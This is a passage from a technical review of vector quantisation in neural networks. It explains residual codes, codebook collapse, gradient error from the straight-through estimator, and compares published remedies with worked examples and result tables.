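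But the bound also includes a penalty for having several quantisers, which grows with N. In this example, with two quantisers and 95% confidence, the complete bound is proportional to 5.2 for the dynamic method and 3.5 for the fixed one. The dynamic method therefore has the worse guarantee, and more data would not change this because every term shrinks at the same rate. The larger quantiser would need about twelve heads before the dynamic method had the better guarantee. The inequality alone does not guarantee an advantage.

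The measured gains are small. Liu and colleagues tested the method on the moving-shapes task and the seven Atari games mentioned earlier, and report that it beat fixed capacity on seven of the eight tasks. This counts the better of the two dynamic versions on each task, and each version alone won on six. The average score over all eight tasks was 0.403 with fixed capacity and 0.417 with the hierarchical version. The error ranges for the dynamic method and fixed capacity overlap on all but two of the tasks, Berzerk and Ms. Pac-Man. In Berzerk, the simpler version raised the score from 0.584 to 0.630. In Ms. Pac-Man, both versions lowered it from 0.135 to less than 0.06.

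They also tested teams of agents that send one another messages. In one game, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and both dynamic versions beat the fixed bottleneck. In the other, agents had to escape from ghosts, and only the hierarchical version beat the fixed bottleneck. However, the fixed bottleneck had a single head with 16 codes, or 4 bits, while the dynamic method could use up to four heads with 256 codes each, or 32 bits, so a larger fixed bottleneck might have done just as well.

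Across the eight prediction tasks, the networks selected tighter bottlenecks where their scores were lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that hard tasks may benefit from a stricter limit, or that training may have failed to find the right capacity.

### Keeping detail with residual codes

Residual quantisation adds detail in stages. The network rounds a vector to the nearest code, subtracts that code, and rounds what is left. In the earlier example, the vector (0.8, 0.4) rounds to (1, 0), which leaves a remainder of (−0.2, 0.4). If the codebook also contains (−0.25, 0.25), the remainder rounds to that code in the second stage. The two codes add up to (0.75, 0.25), and the squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.025.

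K codes and D stages give up to K<sup>D</sup> sums. *Autoregressive Image Generation using Residual Quantization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used photographs to compare adding stages with enlarging the codebook. The last column shows how far the reconstructions are from the originals, and lower is better.

| Grid | Codes per position | Codebook | Bits | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
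| 8 × 8 | 1 | 16,384 | 896 | 17.95 |
| 8 × 8 | 1 | 131,072 | 1,088 | 17.09 |
| 8 × 8 | 2 | 16,384 | 1,792 | 10.77 |
| 8 × 8 | 4 | 16,384 | 3,584 | 4.73 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 16,384 | 3,584 | 4.90 |

Making the codebook eight times larger hardly helped, because it added only three bits per position. The last two rows have the same capacity and nearly the same score, so the improvement seems to come from the extra bits rather than from the residual method. The practical advantage of the residual method is a smaller grid, which lets a generator relate distant parts of the picture with less computation.

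Stages also make it easy to vary the capacity. The speech coder in *Towards Bitrate-Efficient and Noise-Robust Speech Coding with Variable Bitrate RVQ* (2025) sets the number of stages separately for each moment. *Switchcodec* (2026) covers rates from 0.89 to 8 kilobits per second with a single audio model.

The drawback is that later codes have no independent meaning. In the example, (−0.25, 0.25) is only a correction to the first code. If the first code stands for a whole large blue circle, adding stages does not separate its attributes. Mistakes can also build up when a generator predicts the codes one after another. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by sampling among nearby codes during training and giving partial credit for codes close to the right one, which a categorical objective normally does not do. Together, these changes improved one generator's score from 14.06 to 13.11,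 where lower is better.

### Sums of codes and continuous paths

Another way to keep detail is to add up several codes without a fixed order. Finding the best set is much harder than finding the single nearest code. Lee and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known fast method always solves it. Codebook features avoid this search by taking the codes individually closest to the latent vector, but these may not add up to the best approximation.

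A plain sum also does not preserve which codes belong together. If "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" each have one code, a red circle with a blue square gives the same sum as a blue circle with a red square. Using separate heads for each object avoids this. When each sum contains many codes, the permitted vectors lie so close together that rounding removes little noise.

A continuous path alongside the discrete one can preserve detail that the codebook loses. D3 needed such a path to work well, and Liu and colleagues found that adding an unrounded option to their pool improved results on some tasks. But the codebook then no longer limits how much information gets through. A single 32-bit number can in principle carry as much information as eight heads with 16 codes each, so the network may rely on the continuous path and make little use of the codes. Errors in the continuous part can also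 build up again over repeated steps. The graph networks of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova avoid this by using ordinary arithmetic for the numbers.

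## Why quantised networks are hard to train

A codebook has its full capacity only if the network uses all its codes, but networks often leave most of a large codebook unused. Researchers call this codebook collapse. In a comparison in *NSVQ* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), VQGAN (a VQ-VAE with an extra loss that rewards realistic pictures) used only 1.4% of its 65,536 codes, so it could pass less than 10 bits at each position instead of 16. The other common failure is that the encoder receives a misleading gradient through the rounding, and each failure can make the other worse.

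Discreteness does not always make training less stable. Kaszyński found that training was more reliable with discrete messages than with continuous ones. However, the image generator DiT became more sensitive to its learning rate when it used a VQ-VAE as its tokeniser.

### A gradient from the wrong place

The straight-through estimator gives the encoder the gradient at the code e<sub>k</sub>, so the encoder learns how the loss changes near the code instead of near its own output z. Lu and colleagues compare the resulting update with the one the encoder would get if the network passed on z unrounded. When z and the code are close, the difference between the two gradients for the encoder's weights is approximately

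J<sup>T</sup>H(e<sub>k</sub> − z)

J describes how z changes with the encoder's weights. H, the Hessian of the loss, describes how quickly the gradient changes as z moves. The error disappears if the code equals z, or if the gradient is constant between them.

Suppose that the decoder's input is a single number x, the loss is (x − 0.6)², and the encoder outputs 0.8. The gradient at 0.8 is 0.4, so training should lower the output. But if the nearest code is 0.5, the gradient at the code is −0.2, and copying it to the encoder raises the output. The two gradients differ by −0.6, which is the curvature of the loss, 2, times the code minus the encoder's output, −0.3. If the nearest code were 0.75, the copied gradient would be 0.3, which is slightly too small but has the right sign.

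The rounded network's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient computed without rounding is only a standard of comparison. It still shows why training is erratic when the codes are far from the latent vectors.

### How a code dies

Suppose the encoder maps every blue object to 0 and every red object to 1, and the codebook has a code at each of these values. An update to the encoder's weights then raises all its outputs by 0.6, which puts blue objects at 0.6 and red ones at 1.6. Both are now closer to the code at 1 than to the code at 0, so both are assigned to it, and the codebook loss pulls it towards their average, 1.1. Once the code reaches 1.1, blue objects are still closer to it (0.5 away) than to the code at 0 (0.6 away).

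No input maps to the code at 0 any more, so training no longer moves it, and it stays dead unless the encoder's outputs move back near it. The decoder now receives the same code for blue and red. The distance between each object's encoder output and its code has also grown from 0 to 0.5, which makes the copied gradient less accurate.

A slower shift might have done no harm. Suppose each chosen code moves a fifth of the way to its latent vectors at each step. If the encoder's outputs rise by 0.05 per step, the codes never trail by more than 0.25, and each colour keeps its own code. If they rise by 0.15, the gap passes 0.5 after five steps, and the blue objects switch to the red objects' code.

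A small batch may contain no blue objects, in which case their code is not updated while the encoder changes. Larger batches should therefore help. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu and colleagues found that a VQ-VAE with 64 codes reconstructed pictures better when they increased the batch size, although some of the improvement may have come from larger batches making the other gradients less noisy.

### Codes that follow the encoder

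*Beyond Stationarity* identifies the shifting encoder as the fundamental cause of collapse and proposes two remedies. The first, NS-VQ, still passes on the nearest code, but it also moves every other code towards the latent vector, with a weight of

exp(−‖z − e<sub>j</sub>‖² / 2σ²)

At the start of training, 2σ² is 1, so a blue object at 0.6 would pull the dead code at 0 with a weight of 0.70, compared with 1 for the chosen code. The method reduces 2σ² by 10% after each epoch (a pass through the training data), so distant codes gradually stop moving. It also lets some of the decoder's gradient reach the chosen code, so that the code can move toward where the encoder's output is about to go.

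Lu and colleagues first derived a rule that moves each code by the estimated drift of the latent vectors near it. Pulling the codes directly towards the current latent vector worked better, so the success of NS-VQ doesn't by itself confirm the theory behind it.

The second remedy, TransVQ, keeps a fixed base codebook and passes it through a small Transformer block to produce the codes the network uses. Training adjusts the block instead of individual codes, so one update can move every code. An earlier method, SimVQ, uses a single linear layer instead of the Transformer block. Lu and colleagues object that a linear layer restricts where the codes can go. In one dimension, it can only multiply them all by the same number, so a code at 0 can never move. They say TransVQ keeps the ordinary method's guarantee of settling on a locally best codebook, but their proof covers only ordinary updates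 with an encoder that has stopped changing.

### A loop from drift to gradient error

*NSVQ*, by largely the same researchers, argues that collapse can reinforce itself. As the encoder moves, the codes lag behind and some stop being used, which leaves the latent vectors further from the remaining codes. This makes the copied gradient less accurate, which may disturb the encoder further.

They tested this in two ways. In the first experiment, they trained an autoencoder without rounding until it converged, placed the codes at the centres of clusters in its latent vectors, and only then introduced rounding. Codebook use still fell as training continued and the encoder kept drifting. In the second, they multiplied the encoder's learning rate by factors from 0.1 to 10. Higher rates made the encoder drift more, and codebook use and picture quality collapsed. With the protection described below,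 the encoder still drifted more at higher rates, but codebook use and picture quality barely changed.

This is good evidence that codes die when they cannot keep up with fast drift, but weaker evidence for the complete loop, because the researchers increased the drift themselves. Neither experiment isolates the loop's last step, in which gradient errors caused by dead codes make the encoder drift faster.

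Their remedy has the confusingly similar name NSVQ and works in three stages:

1. The whole network trains together. Codes close to a latent vector move towards it even if it did not choose them. At the end of most epochs, the method also replaces codes that no input chose with slightly altered copies of codes in use.
2. Once the commitment loss has stopped falling for ten epochs, the encoder stops learning. The decoder and codebook adapt to it for three epochs, without the loss for realistic pictures.
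3. That loss returns, and the decoder and codebook finish training with the encoder still fixed.

The first stage accounts for most of the improvement. On ImageNet, it raised codebook use from 1.4% to 100% and lowered rFID, which measures how far the reconstructed pictures are from the originals as a group, from 3.74 to 2.24. The full procedure reached 2.10, but skipping the second stage gave 2.59, which is worse than stopping after the first. Freezing the encoder does not revive codes that have already died. In a test on faces, freezing without the other protections left codebook use at 36%. NSVQ takes about 20% longer per epoch than SimVQ.

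### Codes in the wrong region

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, trace both failures to a mismatch between the distributions of latent vectors and codes. In one illustration, they scattered latent vectors over one disc and codes over another of the same size. As they moved the discs together, the mean squared rounding error fell from 1.19 to 0.05, and codebook use rose from 2% to 100%. They also proved that codes drawn at random from a distribution must cover the same region as the latent vectors for every code to be used eventually and for the rounding error to shrink to zero as the codebook grows.

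Their main remedy, Wasserstein VQ, adds a penalty for this mismatch. It computes the mean and spread of the latent vectors and of the codes, and measures the distance between two bell curves with those values. In one dimension, the squared distance is

(μ<sub>z</sub> − μ<sub>e</sub>)² + (σ<sub>z</sub> − σ<sub>e</sub>)²

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and z and e stand for latent vectors and codes. After the shift in the example, the latent vectors at 0.6 and 1.6 have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The codes at 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and the same standard deviation. The penalty disappears if both codes rise by 0.6, which gives each colour its own code again. It acts on all the codes, whether or not any input chose them, and leaves the encoder alone.

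Matching the mean and spread works less well if the distribution of the latent vectors is far from a bell curve. In a simulation with two widely separated clusters, Wasserstein VQ used fewer codes than MMD VQ, a slower alternative that compares individual vectors.

These experiments also show that collapse can happen without drift. Fang and colleagues simulated latent vectors whose distribution never changed, and the existing methods still did badly when the codes started far from the vectors. In *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) attached new codebooks to a fixed, pretrained encoder, and ordinary vector quantisation used 0.2% of its 65,536 codes. The experiment with clustered starting codes shows that collapse can also happen without a bad start. Both cases involve a mismatch between the distributions of the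 vectors and the codes, but this describes the problem more than it explains how it arises.

*Transporting Quantiles to Codebook* (Zeng and Shi, 2026) presents FlowVQ, which also matches the two distributions but doesn't assume a bell curve. A small extra network learns to turn random noise into the current latent vectors. Every 1,000 training steps, FlowVQ passes evenly spread points through this network, moves each output towards the centre of the region it represents, and uses the results as the new codes. Zeng and Shi note that the biased straight-through gradient remains.

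The table gives each method's codebook use and rFID. The tests differ in images, networks and training, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Remedy | Pictures | Codes | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-VQ | Faces | 8,912 | 100% used, 14.01 | SimVQ: 100%, 14.37 |
| TransVQ | Faces | 8,912 | 100% used, 13.70 | SimVQ: 100%, 14.37 |
| NSVQ | ImageNet | 65,536 | 100% used, 2.10 | SimVQ: 100%, 2.39 |
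| Wasserstein VQ | ImageNet | 65,536 | 99.6% used, 0.92 | Moving averages: 65.5%, 0.99 |
| FlowVQ | Small photographs | 16,384 | 100% used, 1.40 | VQGAN: 2.8%, 1.65 |

NS-VQ has a small advantage over SimVQ, but not on ImageNet, where it scored 0.561 and SimVQ scored 0.551 after a short training run (lower is better). TransVQ did better than both, with 0.432.

### What the earlier remedies repair

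Most earlier remedies deal with one part of the problem:

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| k-means initialisation | Codes that start far from the latent vectors | Later drift |
| Moving-average updates | Slow or noisy movement of chosen codes | Codes that no input chooses |
| Resetting dead codes | Codes that have already died | Whatever killed them |
| Fixed scalar grid | Codes that lag behind, since none are learned | Gradient error, and empty parts of the grid |
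| Rotation trick | Gradient error | Codes that no input chooses |
| SimVQ | Codes that receive no updates | Limits on where the codes can go |

k-means initialisation places the first codes at the centres of clusters of latent vectors. When Zeng and Shi used it for a codebook of robot movements, the network began by using every code but ended up using 10.89% of them.

Moving averages don't always keep codes in use. They kept all 8,912 codes in use in the test on faces, but only 3% of 100,000 codes when Fang and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE on ImageNet.

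Resets move a dead code to a place where latent vectors currently lie. In the colour example, a reset might move the code at 0 to 0.6. *DES-JEPA* (2026), which describes a codebook for sequences of events, revives dead codes in batches. It also has a penalty for uneven use, which discourages collapse overall but does not repair codes that have already drifted out of use. With both, the network spread its use across the 768 codes about as widely as if it had used 500 of them equally often.

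A fixed scalar grid has no learned codes that could fall behind the encoder, but the encoder may still leave much of the grid unused. In Zeng and Shi's test on small photographs, the encoder used 0.8% of the 16,384 codes in a grid with two levels in each of 14 dimensions, until they added a penalty for uneven use.

The rotation trick treats the step from z to its code as a rotation and a change of length, and passes the gradient back through both instead of copying it. A better gradient does not necessarily revive dead codes. Fang and colleagues tested a different improvement to the straight-through estimator on ImageNet, and it raised codebook use from 2.5% to only 6.5%.

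SimVQ's linear layer moves all the codes at once, and it kept every code in use in most of these comparisons. But in ConceptLM, the language model of Liu and colleagues that predicts four tokens at a time, the codebooks collapsed with a linear transformation or none. They stayed almost fully in use with a non-linear transformation.

### Codebook use, reconstruction and new combinations

Using more of the codebook often improves reconstruction, but the gain is proportionally smaller than the increase in use. In the robot test, FlowVQ used about nine times as many codes as the version that started from k-means, but its error was only 9% lower.

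Using more codes can coincide with worse results. Zeng and Shi also tested OptVQ, a method that spreads latent vectors over the codebook, on crystal structures. When they changed its settings so that it used 1,311 codes instead of 7,110, the share of crystals it reconstructed correctly rose from 18% to 53%. In the *NSVQ* experiments, SimVQ used every code in the reconstruction test, but an image generator built on it scored 20.11, slightly worse than the 19.57 scored by a generator built on the collapsed VQGAN (lower is better).

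Rounding error is a better guide to reconstruction quality than codebook use. Fang and colleagues compared 13 methods on identical latent vectors, with the same number of codes. Ranking the methods by rFID gave almost the same order as ranking them by rounding error (correlation 0.996). The correlation between rFID and codebook use was −0.54, which could be due to chance. A fixed scalar grid used all its codes and had an rFID of 1.23, while the moving-average method used only 65.5% of its codes and had a better rFID of 0.99. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a codebook with the smallest possible rounding error uses every code, but a codebook that uses every code can still have a large rounding error.

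None of these experiments tests new combinations of attributes, and studies that measure both codebook use and accuracy on held-out combinations are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Carmeli and colleagues, who tested a codebook on new combinations of concepts in sender-receiver games. They report that reducing the codebook and commitment losses, which pull latent vectors and codes together, often made the messages more compositional, but that this goal often competed with success at the game. Their finding concerns the distance between latent vectors and codes, so it does not show whether using more of the codes would help.

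Other studies measure different kinds of generalisation:

- A VQ-VAE with Wasserstein VQ, trained on ImageNet, reconstructed faces from another dataset better than the alternatives did, according to Fang and colleagues.
- *Domain Generalization via Discrete Codebook Learning* (2025) reports that moving-average updates help a network cope with pictures from new domains.
- *Selective Visual Representations Improve Convergence and Generalization for Embodied AI* (2023) found that randomly dropping some code probabilities in training evened out codebook use and improved an agent's results.

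Collapse could harm recombination. If blue and red share a code, as in the example, no decoder can reliably draw a new blue object. But once every attribute value has its own code, using more codes may not help, and if codes stand for whole combinations of values, using all of them may even be a bad sign.

Suppose that size and colour always rise together in training, so that all the latent vectors lie on the diagonal of a square. A single codebook can put 100 codes along the diagonal, while a ten-by-ten grid has only ten there. The single codebook uses all its codes, and its mean squared rounding error is a hundredth of the grid's. But a new pairing of size and colour would need one of the grid's other 90 codes. The grid still uses all ten sizes and all ten colours in training if they are counted separately.

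Fang and colleagues prove the same advantage for reconstruction. With equally many possible codes, the best single codebook never has a larger rounding error than the best set of separate heads, and separate heads never do worse than single numbers. In their experiments, the lowest errors were 0.201 for a single codebook, 0.209 for separate heads and 0.231 for single numbers. Choosing a quantiser by reconstruction alone therefore favours a single codebook over the factored codes that might help with recombination. A direct test would hold out combinations from a dataset such as Shapes3D and compare these remedies on the same network, counting the codes in use for each head separately.
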